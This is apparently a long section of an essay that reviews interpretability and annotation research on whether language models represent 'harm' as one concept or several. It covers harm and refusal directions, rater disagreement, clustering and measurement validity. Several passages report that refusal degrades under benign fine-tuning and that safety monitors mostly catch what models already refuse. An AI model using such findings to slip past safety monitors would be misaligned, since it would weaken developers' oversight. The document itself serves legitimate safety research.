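A model may also learn the concept of harm before it learns to refuse. Developers first train a base model on text, and only later train it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that a linear probe can already distinguish harmful from harmless requests in base models. Reblitz-Richardson reports that in OLMo-3, the moral directions after 1,000 training steps had a cosine of 0.869 with those at the end of base training, while the later refusal direction had a cosine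 of only 0.155 with its closest precursor.

This is probably the best evidence for view one. It suggests that the model learns a distinction between harmful and harmless from the writing of many people rather than from one company's policy. But that text leaves out people who write little, and a probe still finds only the version of the distinction that fits its labels.

The distinction is also fairly durable. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the effects of further training on harmless material, such as school mathematics or general instructions. In some runs the model refused less reliably afterwards, but a probe could still pick out harmful requests with an AUROC of about 0.999.

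These studies mostly concern requests, and models may produce harmful text through a different mechanism. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) finds that different types of harmful reply share one mechanism, which fits view one. But the weights that matter for writing such replies barely overlap with those that matter for recognising harmful requests. A probe trained on requests could therefore miss the part of the model that produces harmful replies.

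### One general direction and eleven specific ones

If there is a single concept of harm, one direction in a model's activations should cover both fraud and hate speech. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested how far this is true in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They wrote 100 pairs of requests for each of 11 categories of harm. The two requests in a pair have a similar topic and wording, but only one has a harmful aim. For each category, they subtracted the average activations of the harmless requests from those of the harmful ones to get a direction. They did the same with another 100 pairs drawn from all categories to get a general direction.

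The researchers then removed the general direction from each category's direction:

residual = v − (v·g)g

Here v is the category's direction and g is the general direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product v·g measures how far v extends along g, so the subtraction leaves only the part of v that is perpendicular to g. If general harm were north and fraud were north-east, the residual for fraud would point east.

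Next, they again asked the model whether a request could cause harm, using harmless requests and adding only a residual. If the general direction contained everything that makes a request harmful, the residuals would represent only topics and the model would keep answering "No". This roughly held for five of the 11 categories, including malware and fraud. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had small effects. Those for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen2.5, the residual for hate raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points.

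The same residual made Qwen2.5 refuse only 1 percent of harmless requests, while the residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1 percent of requests. This is further evidence that harmfulness and refusal are different, although categories that affected one more usually affected the other more too.

The three models ranked the categories in nearly the same order by their effect on "Certainly" answers, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Most residuals also moved activations in later layers towards the general harm direction more than random directions did, so the specific parts seem to contribute to a common one. A defender of view one can accept these results and search for the general direction in later layers, but a search in a single early layer could miss much of what the model treats as harmful about hate speech.

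### What counted as harmful

The examples that Park and colleagues give from their data vary in how open to dispute they are. Four of them, in shortened form:

| Category | Harmful request | Matched harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and viruses | Code a virus that deletes files | Code a tool that backs up files |
| Illegal activity | Plan a hidden indoor farm for illegal cannabis | Plan a hidden indoor farm for tomatoes |
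| Adult content | Write a pornographic screenplay | Write a romantic drama |
| Tailored financial advice | Plan to put all my savings into one meme stock | Explain why diversification reduces risk |

Few people would deny that the virus is harmful. Opinions and laws on cannabis differ, and many adults see nothing harmful in a pornographic screenplay. With the savings plan, as with the fasting reply, the person most at risk is the one asking. The list of categories, which comes from an existing dataset, CatQA, also includes lobbying, partisan commentary, retirement planning and adult-themed humour. A company may have good reasons to keep its chatbot away from these subjects, but that doesn't make them harmful.

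Park and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Zhao and colleagues built their clusters from the same two kinds of request. Selecting requests this way produces clean data, but it removes any request on which the model's behaviour conflicts with the label, presumably including some that people would dispute. It also lets the developer's refusal policy influence which examples define harm.

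This filter doesn't apply to Zhao and colleagues' group of harmful but accepted requests, so that group depends more heavily on the label. Someone who disagreed with the label would say that the model had rightly accepted a harmless request. The activations show that the model groups the request with others that carry the same label, but they cannot settle whether the label is right.

Small differences in wording can also affect readings along the harm direction. In 71 of the 75 training runs examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the reading at the last token of the request depended mainly on which token it was. Matching the wording of each pair, as Park and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

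### The disputed cases

Critics of view one object that a detector can do very well on such data and still be useless for disputed texts. If 95 percent of a test set is clear, a detector that gets all of those items right and guesses at random on the rest will score about 97.5 percent. A test set with no disputed items doesn't measure performance on them at all. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a study built on 647 series of requests that it calls "explicitness ladders", contains a related criticism. A detector that mainly flags requests the model would refuse anyway adds little protection.

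Defenders can answer that the disputed share is small in practice. The highest figures come from collections that researchers built to provoke disagreement or bad behaviour, like the DICES conversations. Most people who use a chatbot want help with an email or a recipe. But Li and colleagues' raters still disagreed a good deal about requests fairly near the harmful end of the scale, so severe harm is not always clear.

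Defenders can also send doubtful cases to people and leave the rest to the detector. Running the detector takes little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) presents SIREN, a detector that combines linear probes from several layers. SIREN outperformed open-source guard models, which are separate language models trained to flag unsafe text, while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters. It can also check a reply while the model is still writing it. If such a detector checked a million messages a day and passed on the 1 percent with middling scores, people would have 10,000 messages a day to review.

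This works only if disputed messages get middling scores. A probe trained only on extreme examples may give the fasting reply 0.95 or 0.05, depending on which examples the reply resembles. Training on vote shares should help, as it did for Wulczyn and colleagues' classifiers, but only if the training data includes disputed texts. The reviewers also need a rule for settling disagreements, since they may split three to two as the original raters did. Giving one extra rater the casting vote, as DisaBench did, makes many of the labels depend on that person.

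## View two: look for several concepts of harm, not one

On view two, both sides of a split may be applying different standards of harm, as in the dispute over the fasting reply, and researchers should look inside the model for each standard. A tie-breaking vote makes sense if one side has made a mistake.

### Models that predict individual raters

This view comes from research on labelling, not from interpretability. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two opposing answers cannot both hold. Plank distinguishes this variation from errors, such as slips of attention, but concedes that separating the two is an unsolved problem. Plank also divides researchers into those who resolve the variation, by voting or by discarding disputed items, and those who train on all the answers.

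Majority labels can even contradict each other. Suppose that two posts contain the same phrase, and different people rate each post. If most of the first post's raters find the phrase offensive and most of the second's don't, the training data labels one post as hate speech and the other as harmless, although every rater was consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) give this example in *Dealing with Disagreements*, and their solution is to predict each rater separately. For a choice between two labels, their main design amounts to one probe per rater:

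P(rater r answers "yes") = sigmoid(w_r·h + b_r)

Here h is the text's representation in BERT, an older language model, and is the same for all raters. Each rater r has their own weights w_r and constant b_r, which training updates only on texts that rater labelled. Training also adjusts BERT, unlike in ordinary probing, so the raters' labels affect h too.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech, and a second dataset labelled for six emotions. They took a majority vote of the labels their model predicted for each rater and compared the result with a model trained on majority labels. Their model did as well or better on all seven tasks. The spread of its predictions also matched how much real raters disagreed better than the usual measures of a model's confidence did.

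*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used far more raters. Its data has 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each, from 17,280 people, most of whom rated only about 20 comments. The model learns a list of numbers for each rater and each demographic group, as a film recommendation system does for its users, and combines them with a representation of the comment. The person running the system specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of these averages.

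A standard classifier that gives one answer per comment had an average error of 0.90 points when predicting individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The error was 0.81 for a version of the jury model that used only the raters' groups, and 0.61 for the full model. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the full model.

These models predict what a person would answer, but they don't show whether another model, such as a chatbot, represents that person's concept of harm. To find out, a researcher has to leave the model under study unchanged and look for several directions in its activations.

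### Two ways to disagree about "funny"

Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) did this with a film recommender in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*. The recommender had learned a list of numbers for each film from users' star ratings alone. Some users had also tagged films with words such as "funny" or "violent", and the team used these tags to look for a direction for each word in the space of those numbers. They called the directions concept activation vectors. Each one comes from positive and negative examples, like a linear probe's w.

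Users can disagree about a word in two ways. In degree disagreement, they agree on which of two films is more violent, but disagree on how violent a film must be to count as "violent". In sense disagreement, they mean different things by the word. For example, if one user means slapstick by "funny" and another means dry political satire, they would rank the same films differently.

To allow for differences of degree, Göpfert and colleagues compared films only within one user's tags. They chose w to make this sum small:

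loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−w·(h_i − h_j)))

The sum runs over all pairs in which the same user applied the tag to film i but not to film j, and h_i and h_j are the two films' numbers. A pair adds little to the loss if h_i is well above h_j. Each pair comes from a single user, so a difference in strictness between users does not count as an error.

Each user u then has a personal threshold, τ_u, and the word applies to a film for that user if w·h ≥ τ_u. The team chooses the τ_u that misclassifies the fewest of the user's own tags. Several values often do equally well, and a natural choice is the middle of the widest gap between tagged and untagged films.

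*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption about harm. It models the severity that rater r perceives as f_r(V), where V is a text's underlying severity and f_r never decreases. Raters may be strict or lenient, or may hardly distinguish moderate from severe cases, but no two of them can rank a pair of texts in opposite orders, so the model rules out sense disagreement by assumption. The paper notes that if severity has several dimensions, researchers need a separate score for each.

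### Six replies and two groups of raters

An invented example shows how the two kinds of disagreement look to someone training a probe. A user asks how to lose weight, and a chatbot gives six different replies. For simplicity, each reply has only two activations, one that rises with physical danger and one that rises with contempt for the user.

| Reply | Danger | Contempt |
|---|---|---|
| A. Take a daily walk | 0 | 0 |
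| B. Take a daily walk, with a joke about the user's weight | 0 | 2 |
| C. Skip breakfast | 1 | 0 |
| D. Skip breakfast, with a remark that fat people are lazy | 1 | 3 |
| E. Fast for one day | 2 | 0 |
| F. Fast for five days | 3 | 0 |

Suppose first that everyone judges the replies by danger. Cautious raters label C, D, E and F unsafe, and permissive raters label only F unsafe. The two groups disagree about half of the replies, and kappa between them is 0.18. Yet the single direction w = (1, 0) reproduces every label, with a threshold of 0.5 for the cautious raters and 2.5 for the permissive ones. A researcher who looked only at kappa might have given up looking for this shared concept.

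Suppose one group judges by danger and labels E and F unsafe, while the other judges by contempt and labels B and D unsafe. A score that matches the first group's labels must rank E and F above B and D, and one that matches the second group's must do the reverse. Moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the replies, so no single score can match both groups, even with a separate threshold for each.

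A single direction can still score fairly well. Each group's labels yield eight comparisons between an unsafe reply and a safe one. Four of the danger raters' comparisons contradict four of the contempt raters', so one direction can get at most 12 of the 16 right, or 75 percent. The direction (1, 0.9) achieves this, but it gives its highest score to D, which the danger raters consider safe. The researcher would have found a blend that neither group would recognise as its own idea of harm. Two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), get all 16 comparisons right.

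Real disputes can resemble the second case. Sap and colleagues' conservative raters were stricter than other raters about some kinds of post and more lenient about others, which a difference in thresholds alone cannot explain.

Average scores are a poor guide to whether experts have different concepts in mind or one is simply stricter. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on three experts who scored AI replies about mental health. One expert gave 92 percent of the replies (332 of 360) the same low score for how well they kept appropriate boundaries, while another's scores ranged from 3 to 5. The low scorer also gave the highest ratings for severity and likelihood of harm. The paper concludes that the experts had different concepts in mind, but a stricter expert with the same concept would also give low marks for quality and high ones for harm. To tell the difference,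 researchers would have to check whether the experts ranked the replies differently, but the low scorer's boundary scores provide little information about ranking because nearly all of them are the same.

### Sorting raters by what they mean

In the example, the researcher knows who belongs to which group. Göpfert and colleagues have to discover the groups and the directions together. For a chosen number of senses, s, their algorithm works as follows:

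1. Divide the users into s clusters.
2. Fit one direction, w_k, to the tags of each cluster k, using the loss above.
3. Move each user to the cluster whose direction best explains that user's tags.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody moves or the fit hardly improves.

In step 3, the best direction for user u is the one that puts the most of that user's pairs in the right order:

k_u = the k that maximizes the number of pairs (i, j) with w_k·h_i ≥ w_k·h_j

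Suppose there are four danger raters and four contempt raters, and the starting clusters are slightly wrong. Cluster 1 has three danger raters and one contempt rater, and cluster 2 has the opposite mix. Fitting a direction to each cluster might give (1, 0.3) for cluster 1 and (0.3, 1) for cluster 2. Cluster 1's direction gets three of the misplaced contempt rater's eight comparisons right, and cluster 2's gets all eight, so this rater moves to cluster 2. For the misplaced danger rater, cluster 2's direction gets four of eight right and cluster 1's gets all eight, so this rater moves to cluster 1. When the researcher fits the directions again, each cluster contains only one kind of rater. On the team's own data, the process took at most five rounds.

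To choose s, the researchers start with one direction, try two, then three, and stop when another sense barely improves the average fit.

They first tested the method on artificial data with 25,000 users and 10,000 films, where they knew what each user meant. One word had three senses, and each user kept to one of them. A single direction put only 61.5 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Clustering raised this to 92.2 percent. Two other words had the same meaning for everyone, and the method scored 99.2 percent on them with or without clustering. The test favoured the method because the data contained exactly the kind of structure it was designed to find.

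The team then made a more realistic test from MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings and tags. They replaced the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" with "funny", choosing one of the three as each user's meaning. Clustering raised accuracy from 70.5 to 87.4 percent. A further test used 100 people's comparisons of films on 60 attributes. The rank correlation between the directions' scores and the comparisons of people not used in training rose from 0.523 to 0.667. The method found about four senses per attribute.

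Four senses seems like too many. All 60 attributes averaged at least 2.5 senses, even "animated", for which it is hard to think of three meanings. A control also suggests that the method finds senses too easily. The team invented a tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which there was no reason to expect the recommender to represent. One direction scored 50.5 percent, as expected, but clustering raised this to 59.3 percent. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that extra clusters can improve accuracy by overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data. Part of the gain on the 60 attributes may also come from overfitting. But the improvement on the merged "funny" tag was almost twice as large as on the control, so overfitting probably doesn't explain all of it.

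The same procedure could in principle run on a language model, with replies in place of films, "unsafe" labels in place of tags, and the model's activations in place of the recommender's numbers. It requires a record of which rater gave which label, which rules out the majority labels in the Kaggle data. Each rater must have labelled at least one reply safe and another unsafe, and the model must have learned the distinctions that the raters draw. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares separate directions for moral concerns such as care and fairness, but takes these categories from a psychological theory, not from groups of raters who disagree.

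### Few labels from each rater

Twenty labels are far too few to fit a direction for one person. With 1,024 activations per text, as in GPT-2 medium, a linear probe can almost always separate 20 texts perfectly, even if the rater labelled them by flipping a coin. A probe fitted to those random labels would do no better than chance on new texts.

Supporters of view two answer that raters can share most of what a model learns. In jury learning, a rater with few labels benefits from the labels of similar people. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped raters by how often they agreed, then trained on the groups' labels. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this worked better than training on majority labels or training a separate model for each rater. But the researchers scored their models against majority labels, a practice Plank had criticized in this field.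 They also based the number of groups on the smallest number of labels any text had received, often three, and preferred odd numbers to avoid ties. Their results are therefore good evidence that grouping helps with sparse data, but they don't show that the raters held three distinct views.

A shortage of labels may also matter less than it seems. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. Raters who had given fewer labels than others in the same dataset were not significantly harder to predict, but this can't show how well the algorithms would do if every rater gave only a few labels.

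The algorithms made larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others. This is partly inevitable, because some of the 15 algorithms only predict averages. It is still a problem for view two, because the people whose concepts are most likely to be missing from a majority label are also the hardest to model.

### Groups that disagree among themselves

A researcher could avoid the shortage by fitting one direction per demographic group, but that direction may match the views of hardly anyone in the group. In most of the studies of raters, group membership explained little of the variation, and in jury learning it improved predictions less than knowing the individual rater. Gordon and colleagues warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group's average, so they model individuals.

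Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 ways. Demographic information improved predictions mainly when raters had largely agreed on the training texts and disagreed on the test texts. In one favourable case, it raised AUROC from 0.647 to 0.660. In other cases, it made no difference or acted as noise.

Clustering raters by their labels avoids assuming that people of the same background agree, but the clusters have no names. If a researcher finds that direction 2 predicts the labels of 31 people, someone still has to read the texts that score high on direction 2 and work out what those people object to. That interpretation is as open to dispute as the name given to a sparse autoencoder feature.

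### How many concepts to look for

The number of concepts grows quickly if raters' judgments depend on whom a text is about. With eight groups of raters and eight groups that texts can target, covering every combination takes 64 classifiers, and some combinations have almost no data. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) proposes learning one component per group of raters and one per target group, then adding the two, so 16 components are enough. This assumes that the two influences mostly add up. For example, older women's ratings of posts about Muslims would have to follow largely from how older women rate in general and how people rate posts about Muslims in general.

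Using more directions to detect harm also produces more false alarms. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless texts, independently of one another, then about 40 percent of harmless texts will trigger at least one detector, and with enough detectors nearly all of them will.

Göpfert and colleagues use a stopping rule to prevent this, but it probably needs to be stricter, given the four senses per attribute. A researcher could also run the whole procedure on a meaningless label, such as the odd-year tag, and accept a new sense of the real label only if it improves the fit clearly more than a new sense of the meaningless one does. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check beforehand whether splitting is worthwhile. Its statistical framework separates an item's difficulty from raters' biases and passing noise, and includes a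 diagnostic for whether a task is better described by one truth shared by all raters or by a separate truth for each.

### Whose concept should govern

Suppose the search finds one direction for danger and another for contempt in a chatbot's activations. Reply D scores high on contempt and fairly low on danger. The developer still has to decide whether the chatbot may send it, because the activations don't determine whether a reply is acceptable.

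One proposal is to defer to the people a text is about. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that members of a targeted group are the most affected and usually have the most relevant experience. Its system predicts which group a comment targets, and then how members of that group would rate it. On 100 hand-checked comments, the predicted list of groups was entirely right for 58 percent and at least partly right for 81 percent. Even with perfect predictions, deferring to the targeted group would not settle many disputes. Members of the same group often disagreed about posts in ModelCitizens, and the fasting reply doesn't target any group.

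Gordon and colleagues leave the choice to whoever selects the jury. They asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for a hypothetical platform, and could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the original labellers, and the juries changed an average of 13.6 percent of decisions. The changes were concentrated among the comments that raters had disagreed about most. But the method works equally well for a moderator who wants to exclude a group or select racist jurors. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use a jury to evade blame for its own decisions. Gupta and colleagues let developers assign a numerical weight to each group's view, depending on whom the text is about. This makes the choice visible, but the developer still has to justify the weights.

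The best defense of view two is that researchers can search for several concepts without deciding which one is really harm. They can report, for example, that a model distinguishes danger from contempt and that its refusals depend on only one of them. Readers who care about either can use the result. This defense no longer works once a developer uses a detector for these concepts to block messages or change the model's training, because a message is either blocked or sent, so one group's standard prevails.

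## View three: replace "harmful" with narrower questions

The five people who rated the fasting reply may disagree about less than their labels suggest. All five might accept that a five-day water fast makes some people faint, that the reply tells the user to see a doctor first, and that someone with an eating disorder could read it. They disagree about whether these facts make the reply unsafe. On view three, researchers should ask raters narrower questions about such facts, search the model for the answers, and leave the word "harmful" out of the search.

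### Why "harmful" is hard to define

Two people who disagree about whether a painter used oils still agree about what oil paint is, and an expert can settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they probably also disagree about what makes something a work of art. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) uses this contrast to introduce concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use leads to endless disputes in which each side has respectable arguments.

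Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport in which teams bowl at objects, nobody keeps score, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, and others on direction, height or spin. Every team needs all of these qualities to some degree, but supporters rank the qualities differently. The largest group of supporters can call its team the champions, much as a majority label adopts the most common judgment, but the other supporters don't accept this as proof that the team plays best.

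Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and "harmful" meets most of them:

| Gallie's condition | Does "harmful" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word passes judgment | Yes, although Gallie was writing about valued achievements, and harm is something to avoid |
| What it judges has several parts | Yes, such as how bad the outcome is, how likely it is, who suffers and whether they agreed to the risk |
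| People can rank the parts differently | Yes |
| Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Voice cloning, for example, made it riskier to share a recording of someone's voice |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Often in public debate, but a rater filling in a form may never learn that anyone disagreed |
| All sides accept the authority of one original example | Only loosely. They share clear cases, such as instructions for poisoning someone, but no founding example |
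| Competition between the uses plausibly improves on the original | Unclear |

"Harmful" fits the last two conditions least well, and Gallie added those to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones. In a confused dispute, people use one word for two things and have no reason to go on arguing once they notice. The danger raters and contempt raters in the earlier example could be having such a dispute, and asking them two separate questions would then settle it. But if "harmful" is essentially contested, raters could give identical answers to every narrower question and still disagree about what is harmful. Asking narrower questions would make the search clearer in either case, but it would end the dispute only if the dispute was confused.

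Professionalism in medicine seems to be a contested concept. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describes two camps that both claim the physician William Osler as their predecessor. They give different weight to goods such as autonomy and accountability, though neither has its facts wrong. Bowker considers ranking such goods a moral judgment, so the camps can disagree without either being mistaken.

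"Harmful" is also difficult because it seems to both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call such concepts thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish", which normally condemns an act but also describes it as putting one's own interests first. "Bad" is a thin concept because it condemns an act while describing almost nothing about it. Someone who calls a reply harmful predicts that it will leave a person worse off and counts this against the reply. The rater who thinks adults may fast if they want to could accept the prediction and reject the criticism, but the form records only "safe".

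### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that computer scientists do this too, but tend to confuse a concept with the procedure they use to measure it. One of the paper's examples is software that helps US healthcare providers choose patients for extra care. The software predicts each patient's future costs, assuming that people who need more care cost more. But patients with poor access to care cost less than other patients with the same needs, and only 18 percent of the patients one such model selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this problem. Likewise, a probe can predict its labels perfectly even if the labels measure the wrong thing.

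Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a framework from the social sciences that separates four levels. They illustrate it with an attempt to measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning", for every possible group.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition. The researchers choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people. They also list the patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. A text's score is the number of times these patterns occur.
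3. The instruments are the means of finding the patterns, including the raters' guidelines and the rule for combining their answers.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the crowd-workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. Raters in the fasting example faced the same kind of problem with the "safe or unsafe" form.

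Keeping the levels separate makes it easier to see which one a dispute is about. In Wallach and colleagues' example, a coworker might notice that the list of patterns omits slurs, and disabled people might object that it omits calling them "inspirational". Both are criticisms of the definition, so training the raters better would not answer them. But if a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total, the definition can stay as it is. People without technical training can also argue about a written definition far more easily than about a classifier.

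Wallach and colleagues argue that testing a measurement against labelled data, as some researchers already do, establishes only one narrow kind of validity. They would also check that a measure of demeaning text doesn't merely pick up hostile text. This check, called discriminant validity, is especially useful for probes, because hostile and demeaning texts overlap in ordinary data, so a probe that detects only hostility can score well on held-out labels for demeaning text. A researcher could test for this by running the probe on angry texts that demean nobody and on friendly texts that demean disabled people by calling them inspirational.

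### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Even a well-chosen question can produce unusable labels if raters don't know whether to give their own views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive instructions invite raters' own views, while prescriptive ones ask them to apply a single view set out in guidelines. They think most datasets on subjective matters do neither properly, so the labels are neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

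They compared the two approaches by giving three groups of 20 raters different instructions and having all 60 label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
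| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given only the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal feelings. Disagreement in both groups also tended to fall on the same posts, and Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with the definition fell back on their own views. View three therefore requires more than replacing "harmful" with a shorter or more official-sounding phrase. A researcher who wants raters to apply a rule needs to spell it out. How much definitions help depends on why raters disagree.

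A kappa of 0.78 is evidence that the guidelines are clear, but not that they describe hate speech correctly. Raters would also agree almost perfectly about whether a post contains the letter Q, which has nothing to do with hate speech. With descriptive instructions, the researcher may want to record raters' disagreement.

The instructions given to raters also determine what a probe can find. A probe trained on raters' own opinions predicts opinions, while one trained on labels that follow guidelines predicts what counts as hateful under those guidelines. The researcher can publish the guidelines with the result.

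### Four questions in place of one

A researcher who asks whether a chatbot "knows" that the fasting reply is harmful could be asking at least four different questions, each needing its own labels and its own test.

**Does the text name a weapon?** This is the easiest question to label. The guidelines list guns, bombs and blades made for fighting, and include a rule for doubtful cases, such as counting a kitchen knife only if someone uses it to threaten or injure. The researcher writes pairs of sentences that differ in one object, such as a guard putting a pistol or a radio on a table, and trains a probe to tell them apart. To check that the probe hasn't just learned a list of words, the researcher trains it on guns and bombs and tests it on crossbows. The researcher then subtracts the probe's direction from the activations and asks the model whether the text mentions a weapon and, as a control,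 whether it mentions a vehicle. If only the answer about weapons changes, the model has a general category of weapons and uses it to answer. A museum catalogue of weapons would also score high on the probe, so this is not evidence that the model detects danger.

**Does the model predict injury?** This question concerns what would happen if people followed the reply, so the researcher needs labels from medical studies, or from doctors' estimates of how many out of 1,000 healthy adults would need treatment afterwards, rather than from raters' reactions. The test texts should vary the danger and little else, for example by changing a fast from one day to five or a dose from two tablets to forty. They should also include calm descriptions of dangerous activities and alarming descriptions of safe ones, or the probe may learn tone instead of danger. If the probe works, its scores rise with the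 doctors' estimates. The researcher then adds the probe's direction to the model's activations while the model continues a story about someone who followed the advice. If the character gets hurt more often, the model uses this estimate of danger to predict events. The raters could all accept that result and still disagree about whether adults should be free to take the risk.

**Does the model predict that a stated policy forbids the reply?** The researcher writes two policies. Policy A forbids any plan to go without food for more than a day. Policy B allows such plans if the reply advises seeing a doctor. Trained raters apply each policy to each reply, and the model receives the policy together with the reply. The fasting reply breaks policy A but not policy B, so a probe for violations should score it high after policy A and low after policy B. If the score stays the same, the probe has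 probably found something about the reply itself, such as how dangerous it is. The researcher can also move the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model changes its answer about what the policy allows. A positive result would show that the model can apply a written rule, but not that the rule is sensible or that the model will obey it.

**Does the model predict that a named group would object?** The researcher needs opinions only from members of the group, for example people who have recovered from an eating disorder. The researcher asks 50 of them whether they would object to the reply and records the share who say yes. If they split about evenly, this share has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between replies could be due to chance. The researcher repeats this for other groups, names one group in each prompt, and trains a probe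 to predict the share who object. The important test uses groups that were absent from the training data. The researcher compares the probe's predictions with members' answers and with outsiders' guesses about those members, since the two often differed in ModelCitizens. If the predictions are closer to the guesses, the model has probably learned a stereotype of the group.

The five invented replies in this table show how the answers can differ. The policy forbids long fasts and full song lyrics, and the group is again people who have recovered from an eating disorder.

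| Reply | Names a weapon | Likely to lead to injury | Policy forbids it | Group objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a five-day water fast | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guide to cleaning an antique musket | Yes | No | No | No |
| Route up an icy ridge without a rope | No | Yes | No | No |
| Full lyrics of a recent song | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cheerful advice to count every calorie | No | No | No | Yes |

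Texts like the last four are essential because the answers tend to be correlated in ordinary data, as harmfulness and refusal are. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers, so collecting 100 texts for each would take 1,600 in total, and some would be hard to find.

Once the researcher has four separate directions, they can subtract each one in turn and count how often the model still refuses. They might find that refusals depend on the policy and hardly at all on predicted injury. That finding is more useful to a developer than the claim that the model "represents harmfulness".

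Researchers have trained probes for as many as 55 kinds of harm, but dividing harm into topics is not the same as asking narrower questions. People can disagree about what counts as hate speech just as they disagree about what counts as harmful.

### Starting from the model's own concepts

People wrote all four questions, and the model may divide texts differently. A researcher can instead start from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.

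The dispute can return when researchers name a feature. Suppose a feature is active on texts about long fasts, sunbeds, climbing without a rope and high-interest loans. One researcher might call it "harmful" and another "risks that people choose for themselves". The second name is better because it is easier to prove wrong. If it is right, the feature should be active on a text about riding a motorcycle without a helmet, but not on one about spiking a stranger's drink. The name "harmful" can't be tested this way until someone decides whether chosen risks count as harm.

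Even a careful name for a feature goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers still debate what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. Candidates include the inputs that activate it and the behaviour it leads to. A feature that is active on texts about dangerous activities might stand for danger, or for activities that usually come with a warning. To tell which, a researcher would need dangerous texts without warnings and harmless texts with them.

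Depending on the settings a researcher chooses, a sparse autoencoder may also find either one broad feature or several narrow ones that represent the same content. Researchers often treat this splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the true set of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and researchers could likewise judge a set of features by how well it helps them predict and control a model. If so, looking inside the model doesn't settle whether harm is one concept or twenty, because a broad feature and several narrow ones could both be useful.

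Another way to avoid reading human ideas into a model is to invent new words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world up differently. They give the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracks whether a text is positive or negative. They would call its concept sentiment_M (M for "machine") as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

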